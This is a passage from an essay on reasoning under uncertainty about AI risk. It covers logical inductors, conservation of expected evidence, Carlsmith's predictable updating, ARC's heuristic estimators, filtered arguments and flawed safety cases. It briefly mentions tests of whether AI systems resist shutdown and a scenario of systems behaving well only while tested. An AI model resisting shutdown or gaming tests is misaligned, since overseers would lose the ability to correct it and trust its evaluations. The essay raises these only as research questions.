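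The price of every statement converges, whatever the order in which a computable process publishes the theorems. If a price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6, making 20 cents each time. So a logical inductor's prices can't swing forever, as the trolled mathematician's probabilities do. The limiting prices are coherent. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable statements, and strictly between 0 and 1 for statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

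The prices are also well calibrated, within limits. Among provable or refutable statements priced near 0.8, the proportion that are true settles near 0.8 if it settles at all, but it may not. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each group are all true if a certain remote digit is even and all false if it is odd. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each statement. But if a group of a million true statements is followed by a group of ten million false ones, the proportion of statements priced at 0.5 that have turned out true swings from more than half to less than half.

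Logical inductors also come to treat their own later prices as reliable. Roughly, once a logical inductor has run long enough, its current price for a statement, conditional on its later price being above 0.9, is about 0.9 or more. Anyone who expects to keep thinking can reasonably treat their later credences the same way, since those will draw on more proofs.

### How soon the prices become good

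All these results concern what happens eventually. They give no useful deadline, and the criterion cannot supply one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set every price on day 23 to zero, or ruin the prices on any finite number of days. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the prices on a particular day are any good.

The algorithm is also extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It doesn't determine which questions are worth thinking about, so it can't help Ana decide whether a digit is worth an hour of her evening. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the position on old evidence, such as Mercury's orbit, as interesting but unclear.

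Some of the limits apply to every possible algorithm. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic, a system of probabilities for scientific reasoning, to meet two conditions. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which suggests including arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show how badly these conditions conflict.

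Mercier and colleagues begin with a well-known framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, which gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, including truths that no one can prove from the usual axioms. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could define them, "has probability 1" would define truth for statements of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. Gaifman and Snir knew of the problem and proposed requiring definable probabilities only for simple empirical statements. Mercier and colleagues reply that this removes the reason for including arithmetic.

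They then try a weaker system based on what is provable instead of what is true. Its probabilities can be defined in arithmetic but still can't be computed. The same is true of a logical inductor's limiting prices, which are coherent. Its price on any given day can be computed but may be incoherent. A logical inductor also does not satisfy a condition that Gaifman and Snir kept, that checking every instance of a general law would eventually make the reasoner certain of the law. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can satisfy that condition and also be coherent in the limit.

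### Changing credences without conditionalizing

Each day, a logical inductor works out new prices at which a longer list of traders, with a longer list of theorems, would have nothing to gain, instead of getting them from the previous day's prices by conditionalization. The price of a remote digit can therefore fall from 0.15 to 0.10 because a bad trader has dropped out, even if no new theorem mentions that digit. The algorithm also prices only finitely many statements each day and leaves those it has not yet reached at 0, so a price can rise from 0, which conditionalization never allows.

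Conditionalizing on early prices can produce impossible probabilities. On day 17, "A and B" might cost 12 cents while B costs 1 cent, because the prices do not yet reflect the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than B. Dividing the first price by the second would give A a probability of 1,200% given B, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 1. With that cap, they prove that conditionalizing a logical inductor on a new axiom yields a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. Conditionalization is therefore still a good way to add an assumption, but it isn't how the prices improve from day to day.

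On the phone, Ana failed to meet Jeffrey's conditions for conditionalization, but he had already accepted that rational credences can change in other ways, a position he called radical probabilism. Suppose Ana glimpses her neighbour's driveway at dusk and becomes 90% sure that it is empty. She hasn't learned any statement for certain, so she can't conditionalize. Under Jeffrey's best-known rule, she averages her credence given an empty driveway, 0.47, and her credence given a car, 0.03, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives about 0.43. The rule works only if those two credences stay the same, so it doesn't apply to her sister's remark about the garage. Jeffrey did not think that this rule, or any other single rule, was compulsory.

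Demski extends radical probabilism to logical uncertainty, with logical induction as the main example of how credences can change in a disciplined way without conditionalization. A defender of conditionalization could reply that we can describe any such change as conditionalization if we invent suitable evidence, but that description doesn't help us decide which change to make. Suppose Ana's credence that her neighbour was away rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of six. We could say that she conditionalized on "I had the experience that just moved me", which was six times as likely if her neighbour was away as if not. But we calculated the six from her new credence, so she couldn't have used it to choose that credence.

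Radical probabilists therefore need another way to rule out whims, and the market gives them part of one. If Ana's credence moved between 0.2 and 0.6 on a whim forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a $100 ticket from her for $20 and sell it back for $60. A single whim isn't exploitable in this way, because a logical inductor can have unreasonable credences on any finite number of days. To criticise Ana for moving to 0.6 once, we still need a reason specific to that change, such as Pettigrew's point that she had ruled nothing out.

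### Claims that no proof will settle

No list of theorems will ever include "advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe" or its negation. Some of the reasoning behind logical induction still applies to this claim, because a trader can profit from a changing price without waiting for an answer. Suppose Ana's credence rises to 0.08 after every worrying essay and returns to 0.02 after every reassuring one, and this never stops. If a ticket pays $100 in the event of a catastrophe, a trader can repeatedly buy it from her at $2 and sell it back at $8, making $6 each time whether or not a catastrophe ever happens. A trader can also profit either way when her credences in the premises and conclusion of an argument don't fit together. So she should expect her credence to settle down as she hears more arguments, and to fit her other credences.

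This doesn't tell her where it should settle. The price of a remote digit approaches 0.1 because the theorem list keeps revealing earlier digits, and traders who were wrong about them lose money. Calibration also depends on answers being revealed. For a statement that the axioms never settle, the criterion requires only that the limiting price be strictly between 0 and 1 and coherent with the others, so two logical inductors with the same theorems can end at different prices. Two people who had considered every argument about AI could likewise settle on 0.02 and 0.2, and this theory would not show that either was mistaken.

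Observations can narrow the gap. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor can also learn from data, and in the limit predicts a sequence of observations about as well as any computable method could. Ana and Tom could therefore apply their ways of reasoning to questions that will be answered, such as whether the next AI system will resist being switched off in a particular test, and see whose credences are more accurate. After enough tests, they would know which of them to trust about the next one. To trust the same person about a catastrophe, they would have to argue that this person's reasoning also works for systems far more capable than any they had tested, and none of these theorems shows that it does.

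## Whether you may foresee which way an argument will move you

Ana may not know where her credence in a catastrophe should settle, but if she expects to become more worried, it seems that she should become more worried now. The exact form of this idea is the rule of conservation of expected evidence, which requires today's credence to equal the average of the credences one expects to hold later. Mathematicians also call this the martingale property.

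### What the laws of probability require

The rule follows from coherence and conditionalization. Let H be a hypothesis and E something you may be about to observe.

1. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it. So Cr(H) = Cr(H and E) + Cr(H and not E).
2. By the definition of a conditional credence, Cr(H and E) = Cr(H|E) × Cr(E), and likewise for "not E". So Cr(H) = Cr(H|E) × Cr(E) + Cr(H|not E) × Cr(not E).
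3. Someone who conditionalizes will move to Cr(H|E) if E turns out true and to Cr(H|not E) if it turns out false. The right-hand side is therefore the average of their possible new credences, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

Before Ana looked at her neighbour's driveway, her credence was 0.2. She thought there was a 0.38 chance that the driveway would be empty, which would raise her credence to 0.47, and a 0.62 chance that she would see a car, which would lower it to 0.03. The average of those two credences, weighted by their chances, is also 0.2.

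The rule's name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, illustrates the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld described in 1631. Accusers took a woman's fear as proof of guilt, but they also took her calm as proof. If fear makes guilt more probable, calm has to make it less probable.

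The rule limits only the average change, so one direction can still be more likely than the other. Suppose your credence is 0.10, and you expect it to rise to 0.11 with probability 0.9 and fall to 0.01 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.099 + 0.001, or 0.10, so you are coherent even though you are 90% sure of becoming more confident. Questions with a deadline often work like this. If you give a volcano a 0.10 chance of erupting this year, equally likely at any time, then six quiet months should lower your credence to about 0.05. You can be 95% sure that those months will be quiet, because the likely fall is balanced by a 5% chance of an eruption, which would raise your credence to 1.

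This rule is easy to get wrong. Demski, who described the troll that misleads mathematicians with true theorems, admits in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) to using a wrong version for some time.

### How likely a large rise can be

The rule also limits the probability you can give to becoming much more confident. Let p be your current credence and r the probability you give to it ever reaching some higher value q. Suppose you stop revising as soon as it does. Your final credence is then at least q if you reach q and at least 0 otherwise, so its average is at least r × q. That average must equal p, so r can be at most p/q.

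If Ana's credence is 0.02, she should give at most a 1 in 4 chance to its ever reaching 0.08, and at most a 1 in 10 chance to its ever reaching 0.2. The same limit applies to credence in survival. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1 in 10 chance to ever dropping to 90%, because their credence in survival would have to grow tenfold.

This also rules out expecting the swings that people often report. A trader could profit without limit if Ana's credence moved between 0.02 and 0.08 forever, but she can't coherently expect even a few such swings. From 0.02, the chance of reaching 0.08 is at most 0.25. From 0.08, the chance of returning to 0.02 is at most 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94. The chance of three round trips is therefore at most 0.013. If she thinks it quite likely that her mood will move her credence up and down three times this month, her credences are incoherent.

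### Carlsmith on becoming predictably more worried

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied these limits to himself in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, and many people who used it became more worried about AI. Carlsmith thinks this was reasonable for people who were surprised by the model. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but he too felt a jolt when he used the new ones.

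Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013 and came to find the argument strong, but it never felt real to him. He could picture a nuclear war but not an AI disaster. For some time he took his calm as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He now trusts his gut less on this subject, partly because it has reacted to things he already knew. A friend once remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith didn't doubt it. Months later, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. Reading about this made him more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, though he would have said beforehand that he was very likely to see something of the kind.

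He shows what is wrong with this using GPT-6, which in 2023 was only a name for some future model. Suppose you are 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". You now put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. But if you would go to 50% on meeting a scary model, your overall figure should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. While you stay at 18%, someone could take advantage of you. You would agree today that, if the model is scary, you will sell them a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because you expect to value the ticket at $20 by then, when you will actually value it at $50.

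Carlsmith believes he made this mistake. In a 2021 report he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of system by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% once such systems exist. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. Under the p/q limit, he should have thought a rise that large less than 50% likely.

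The limit is tightest for very small probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with that credence must be at least 99.998% sure that they will never reach 1%. If they also think GPT-6 will probably be impressive, then seeing that it is can at most double their credence, which would still be negligible. Carlsmith imagines another sceptic who will stay below one in a thousand until the argument passes academic peer review. If this sceptic thinks the argument has a 10% chance of passing, and would go above 1% if it did, they should already be above one in a thousand.

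Carlsmith says people should generally expect evidence to move them towards what they now think is true, so someone who doubts the danger should expect to worry less over time. He allows an exception, with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. You probably won't see the sign, and then your credence will rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive. Similarly, someone might think that advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe, but that good evidence of its safety will come late. They should expect to worry more before they worry less. But the rise in the example is only from 8% to 10%, and someone whose credence jumps to 50% when no sign appears has made a mistake.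 The example also assumes that you get no early clues about the waterfall's size, and Carlsmith expects at least some early clues about AI.

When the present credence and the foreseen one don't fit, the rule doesn't determine which to change. Someone afraid of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once on the plane, but they shouldn't think it more likely now. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and he applies this to unexpected calm as well as to fear. He also warns against defending an old number just to stay consistent. If someone demands your probability that the next president will be a potato, you might say one in 10⁵⁰ and a second later one in 10⁴⁰. By the p/q limit this change is wildly improbable, but the first number was never a considered view, and the same may be true of many people's first numbers for AI risk.

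His advice to side with the future self is convincing where that self will have new data. It is less clearly right in the GPT-6 example, because both the 20% and the 50% are estimates that take for granted that the model is scary smart. They differ in how vividly the person grasps that assumption. The change is therefore more like Ana's phone call about the garage than an ordinary observation, and the rule was derived only for observations.

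### Applying the rule to arguments

The derivation also holds if the hearer already has credences about how an argument will turn out. The physicist checking whether a theory entails Mercury's shift started with a credence of 0.2 in the theory. She gave a probability of 0.28 to finding that it does, which would raise her credence to 0.43, and 0.72 to finding that it doesn't, which would lower it to 0.11. The probability-weighted average of those two credences is 0.2, the same as her starting credence.

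It follows that an argument that could raise your probability should lower it if it fails. Suppose Ana puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.05 and is about to check a new argument for it. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the argument will hold up, which would raise her probability to 0.15. If it fails, she must drop to 0.025, because 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.05. Most people who find a flaw in an argument go back to what they thought before. Someone who always does this, but raises their probability whenever an argument succeeds, can expect it to drift upwards.

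But arguments don't always come as a choice between E and "not E". Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, points out that the betting theorems behind conditionalization hold only if the different things you might learn exclude one another. Arguments often don't, since two arguments can both be sound. Suppose Ana is sure that at least one of two arguments is sound, and gives a credence of 1/3 each to "only the first", "only the second" and "both". She thinks AI is dangerous only if both are sound, so her credence in danger is 1/3. A lecturer is going to prove to her that one of them is sound. Whichever one it is, conditionalizing on its soundness will raise her credence in danger to 1/2.

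She overlooks that the lecturer chose which argument to present. "The lecturer presented the first" and "the lecturer presented the second" cannot both be true. If a lecturer with two sound arguments picks by tossing a coin, the probability that she hears the first is 1/3 (only the first is sound) plus 1/6 (both are sound), or 1/2. Her new credence in danger should therefore be 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3, the same as before.

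The derivation also doesn't apply when an argument introduces a possibility the hearer had never considered, because she couldn't have assigned credences to its outcomes. One response is to adopt the rule as a requirement without deriving it from conditionalization. Van Fraassen proposed such a principle, called reflection, on which your credence in H, given that your later credence in H will be x, should be x. Brian Skyrms generalised it to a martingale principle. Simon Huttegger, working in the tradition of Jeffrey's radical probabilism, argues that the core Bayesian idea, consistent learning, extends to people who take in far less than conditionalization assumes. Logical inductors also come to satisfy roughly this kind of principle with respect to their later prices, though only in the long run.

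### Estimators that take arguments as input

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, have tried to state the rule for arguments directly. They start from a proof checker, a program that takes a mathematical statement and a supposed proof, and either accepts the proof or doesn't. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask for a similar program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, not necessarily proofs, and returns a best guess of its value.

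Much of this guessing relies on the presumption of independence. If you know how likely A and B are but nothing about how they are related, you multiply the two probabilities to estimate how likely both are. For example, suppose you want to know how often x and x + 2 are both prime. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime, so if you presume independence, you should expect both to be prime for about one x in 85.

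Further arguments can overturn the guess. The same reasoning gives one in 85 for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Considering even numbers raises the estimate for x and x + 2, because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, but together all the known corrections raise the original estimate by about 30%.

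A sound argument can also make even an ideal reasoner's estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and you estimate their sum at 0. You then see a proof that A is +1, so you raise your estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and your first estimate was closer.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y|Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. Their first version of the requirement, iterated estimation, is that for any smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

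G(G(Y|Π)|Π′) = G(Y|Π′).

The left-hand side is the estimator's guess, given its current arguments, about what its estimate would be with more arguments. This guess must equal its current estimate. In the paper's example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5, or 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. With all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum. The total drop of 12 is large, but at the start 90 was the best guess about every later estimate.

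Their second version, error orthogonality, is that for any quantities X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y|Π)) × G(X|Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Here Y − G(Y|Π) is the error in the estimate of Y. The equation requires the estimator to see no correlation between this error and any other estimate it could make from the same arguments or fewer. Suppose a forecaster's temperature estimates tend to be too low on days when she also predicts sunshine. She could improve them by adding a degree or two on those days, so she hasn't made full use of what she knows.

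Christiano and colleagues find both versions attractive but hard to use. An estimator might cheat to satisfy the first, by recognising when it is asked to predict its own later estimate and repeating its present one. Both versions also concern the estimator's predictions of its own output, so they give little guidance on what it should estimate in simple cases.

They therefore try replacing self-prediction with accuracy, which requires errors to average out to zero over some range of problems. This has problems in two test cases. One is to estimate the average product of several related random quantities. They prove that finding the accurate weighted combination of even two simple estimates is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting problems that computer scientists believe no fast program can solve.

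The other case is the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, you choose one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible choice. If no number in the table is negative, the permanent can't be negative. Yet the accurate combination of three simple estimates sometimes comes out negative. A more natural way of combining them avoids this but isn't accurate. The choice of which problems to average over is also arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues conclude that an estimator should satisfy some formal version of the requirement, but they have not found a version they are satisfied with.

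ARC has since moved towards narrower problems. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, centres on the "matching sampling principle". This is the conjecture that, for any type of neural network, reasoning from a network's internal numbers can estimate its average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs, on average across networks whose internal numbers are set at random. ARC has an algorithm that beats random sampling for one simple type of network. It eventually wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if the system has never done so in a test.

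The account also shows how estimating by argument differs from sampling. Suppose you want to know what share of the numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. If you check 1,000 of them and find that 520 do, sampling would suggest 52%. ARC's method starts from the presumption that the share is half and the numbers are unrelated, so checking one number tells you nothing about the others, and the estimate stays close to 50%. If the numbers are in fact related, someone has to supply an argument showing how. Trained networks are full of such relations, and by this account ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using them to improve estimates.

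The rule follows from the laws of probability when it is applied to observations. For arguments in general, it is a plausible requirement, but nobody has turned it into a working procedure. Ana can still use it to check her credences if she has some idea of how an argument might change them.

### A book that is sure to convince you

Suppose Ana thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is 0.05, and she hears about a book on AI risk. Twenty of her friends were as sceptical as she is before they read it, and each finished it at about 0.5. She hasn't opened the book and doesn't know what it argues, but she is sure that the same would happen to her. By the p/q limit, she should give herself at most a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 0.5, but she is certain that she would, so she has to change something.

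Whether she should change her credence now depends on why she expects the book to convince her. If a computer had checked a theorem's proof, she should believe the theorem without reading the proof. If the book worked by hypnosis, she could be just as sure of ending at 0.5, but that would give her no reason to move to 0.5 now. A real book could be somewhere in between. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it persuades people with good reasoning that would justify 0.5, and a 0.4 chance that it does so with skilful writing that should leave her at 0.05. She should then move to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.32, before reading it.

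Ana's evidence is testimony about the argument's quality, because she learned how the book affected twenty people whose judgement she knows. The argument itself hasn't moved her, since she hasn't read it. A heuristic estimator of ARC's kind has only the arguments it receives, so it would satisfy iterated estimation by predicting that its later estimate will match its present one. Ana has separate grounds for her prediction, so she must either adjust her present credence to match it or stop trusting her later credence.

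When she reads the book, she should try to tell which kind it is. If she can tell, she will end at 0.5 or 0.05, which average to 0.32 when weighted by the odds she gave. If she can't tell, she should still be at 0.32 when she finishes, however convinced she feels. If she knows she would move to 0.5 whichever kind it is, she shouldn't adopt that credence in advance.

She should also be wary if the book would leave her with worse evidence, for example by making her forget objections. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even when their later evidence no longer supports them. Otherwise their beliefs would foreseeably become less accurate, and they could make themselves more confident of pleasant conclusions by controlling what evidence they have.

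Even if Ana were certain that the book's reasoning was good and moved her probability of catastrophe to 0.5 at once, she would still have a reason to read it. Suppose the argument depends on developers being unable to tell whether a system behaves well only while they are testing it. If a company then found a reliable way to tell, someone who had read the book would know to become much less worried, but Ana, knowing only the conclusion, would not know that the news mattered.

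## How far to trust an argument that may be selected or mistaken

Most arguments reach people because somebody wanted to persuade them. Friends pass on the essays that convinced them, campaigners publish their best case, and hardly anyone writes up an argument that failed. A filtered argument is one that someone passed on because of the side it supports. To respond sensibly to one, Ana has to consider why it reached her as well as what it claims.

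### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) illustrates the problem with two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds. The boxes' owners bid for the services of a clever arguer, and B's owner wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in box B, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favours A. He would have written the opposite conclusion if A's owner had paid more, so his conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. A curious inquirer would list all the signs first and then work out a probability. Her conclusion is evidence about the diamond because it depends on the signs.

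The signs the arguer mentions are still real, but how much they should count depends on how he chose them. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. What we should conclude about the coin depends greatly on how the speaker chose which tosses to report.

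| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three tosses before seeing any results | 0.89 |
| Reported every toss that came up heads | 0.06 |
| Would report three heads whenever there were at least three | 0.59 |

Ana can treat arguments the same way, by asking how likely she was to hear one this good if its conclusion were true and how likely if it were false. Suppose her credence in an AI catastrophe is 0.05, and a campaign hires a gifted writer to argue that one is coming. If she thinks he would produce an essay this good with probability 0.9 in either case, she should stay at 0.05 after reading it. If she thinks the probability is 0.9 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.6 if it isn't, she should move to about 0.07. With those same probabilities, she should drop to about 0.013 if his essay is poor.

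The economist Bryan Caplan made the same point on Econlib in 2019 about weak arguments from a brilliant friend. One of his readers objected that people rarely present the best case they can, since much of what they post is meant to impress their own side. That is a good reason not to infer much from a friend's weak posts, but it applies less to a hired writer, whose job is to find the best case.

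Expectations about how many points an arguer has also matter while he is still talking. Suppose Ana thinks the diamond is equally likely to be in either box, and she knows the arguer has one, two or three signs to mention. She gives these numbers probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 if the diamond is in B, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if it is in A. The first sign doesn't change her credence, because he was sure to have one. When he mentions a second, her credence in B rises to 0.62. A third raises it to 0.71, but if he stops at two, it falls back to 0.5. Yudkowsky described this pattern in a reply to a reader: confidence rises as the arguer adds points and drops when he concludes, because he evidently has no more. If lightning struck him after his second point, Ana should stay at 0.62, because the interruption would not show that he had run out of signs.

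### Why selection is not enough to dismiss an argument

Yudkowsky warns readers in both essays not to use the idea of clever arguers to ignore whatever they dislike. Someone who already follows a debate probably knows their own side's best arguments, so a new argument from the other side gives them no reason to think there are good replies they haven't heard. The arguer's skill also doesn't make his facts false. In Yudkowsky's example, if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

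He meant the story mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. A driver who doesn't want to pay to replace squealing brakes can look for reasons why the car is fine. The driver's safety then depends on the rule "never repair anything expensive", however good the reasons sound. Someone reading about AI can likewise keep going until they find a reassuring essay, if they would rather not worry, or an alarming one, if they are attached to their worry.

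Selection matters less when the hearer can check the reasoning. Tom showed Ana that her credences in two premises and a conclusion were inconsistent, which was true whatever his motives were. But his choice of argument can still mislead her about the arguments he left out, just as a troll can mislead a mathematician with only true theorems. Most arguments about AI also include premises that are judgements of how likely something is, and a skilled writer can choose the ones that sound most plausible.

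### What a listener with limited computing power cannot work out

The Bayesian remedy for filtering is to conditionalize on "Tom told me X" instead of on X. This requires a model of how Tom decides what to say. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski argues that a reasoner with limited computing power can't always apply the remedy, even when the speaker is so simple that she can predict his next remark. He considers a listener who meets four conditions:

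- She gives some probability to the speaker reciting any list of statements that a computer program could generate.
- She believes he is honest, so her credence in X, given that he says X, is 1.
- Her credences in a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A program can compute her credences.

Each condition seems modest, but Demski sketches a proof that nobody can meet all four:

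1. Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of arithmetic one by one, in an order that a program could generate. The listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that he is doing this. Its predictions keep coming true, so her credence in it eventually passes 0.5.
2. If the hypothesis is true, he will reach every theorem sooner or later. So for each theorem, her credence that he will state it at some time is above 0.5.
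3. She believes that whatever he states is true, so her credence in each theorem must also be above 0.5, including theorems he hasn't reached. If arithmetic refutes a statement, its negation is a theorem, so her credence in that statement must be below 0.5.
4. A program that computed her credences could therefore separate all the theorems from all the refutable statements. No program can do that, as the example of Oracle and Contrary showed.

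The listener can easily predict each remark, but her predictions together imply conclusions she cannot compute. Demski compares this to a friendship in which you can predict each day quite well without foreseeing that it will end in romance.

How much this has to do with filtering is open to dispute. One reader attributed the problem to the honesty condition, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. A weaker belief, such as that his next thousand statements are true, needn't cause the same problem. Another thought the difficulty was reasoning now about everything an endless process will produce, whether or not the speaker is honest. Demski partly agreed, and said that as research the result would be better framed as a limit on improving Eisenstat's "untrollable" reasoner. He also acknowledged that the usual Bayesian treatment still seems compelling in practice and that he had no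 convincing everyday example of it failing.

The proof therefore rules out a method that would make the right allowance for every speaker Ana can imagine, though she can still make a rough allowance for Tom's habits. Demski points out that a logical inductor can learn to respond well to selected reports without modelling how anyone selected them, because it would keep losing bets if it responded badly. But as with calibration, this works only for questions whose answers it eventually learns.

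### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument that nobody selected may still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability given that the calculation is sound. If R is the disaster, the overall probability is

P(R) = P(R|sound) × P(sound) + P(R|unsound) × P(unsound).

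Suppose Ana reads an argument that would justify a credence of 0.5 in an AI catastrophe if it were sound. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it is sound, and she would put the risk at 0.01 if it weren't. Her credence should be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.108. So an argument she thinks is probably wrong can still raise her credence more than tenfold. Nearly all of the 0.108 comes from the first term, so the result depends heavily on how likely she thinks the argument is to be sound. If she put that chance at 0.1 instead of 0.2, her credence should be 0.059.

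For arguments that a risk is tiny, the second term usually matters more. Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. You think there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The formula gives just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

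The chance that the report's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory that left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the theory, but their model omitted an important reaction, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

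Their main example is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. It included a calculation that the chance of producing dangerous "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case relied on the Earth's having survived natural particle collisions, though nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, but it relied on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

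A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The essayist Scott Alexander is more precise in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, where he says that if an argument fails, you should return to what you would have believed without it. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a billion players needn't raise their estimate of winning just because they might misunderstand the lottery, since they have no reason to think the mistake would favour them. But when someone starts with a substantial probability of disaster and relies on an argument to lower it, their confidence in the argument limits how far the estimate can fall. If they are 99% sure that the argument is sound, it can cut their estimate by a factor of about 100 at most.

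This is a demanding standard for very low estimates of AI risk. Anyone who accepts Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, but would move to 0.01 if their reasons turned out to be flawed, must be almost certain that those reasons are sound. The formula also limits very high estimates. If an argument has a 0.8 chance of being sound, and the right estimate is 0.99 if it is sound and 0.1 if it isn't, the overall estimate is only about 0.81.

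The hardest number to choose is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues calculated that even if the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, this probability would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000. They saw no good basis for such a low figure. A second, independent argument can help, because both would have to fail. Physicists who studied the black hole risk argued that any black holes the collider produced would quickly decay, and that dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were stable and dangerous.

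Doubt about a source also weakens evidence. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe a Bayesian who averages a source's stated probabilities with other probabilities, giving the stated ones more weight the more she trusts the source. Suppose a company tells Ana that its alarm goes off for 60% of dangerous AI systems and 1% of safe ones. If she fully trusted the company, an alarm would multiply her odds of danger by 60. But if she is only 90% sure that the alarm works as described, and thinks it would otherwise go off for half of all systems, whether dangerous or safe, it should multiply her odds by 10. If the company had said 0.6% and 0.01%, the stated ratio would be the same, but an alarm would multiply her odds by only about 1.1, because almost any alarm would then come from a device that didn't work as described.

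### Declining to act on arguments one cannot judge

All these calculations assume that Ana can estimate how likely a persuasive argument is to be sound, but in some subjects she may have little idea. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) defends not acting on arguments in such cases, however convincing they seem.

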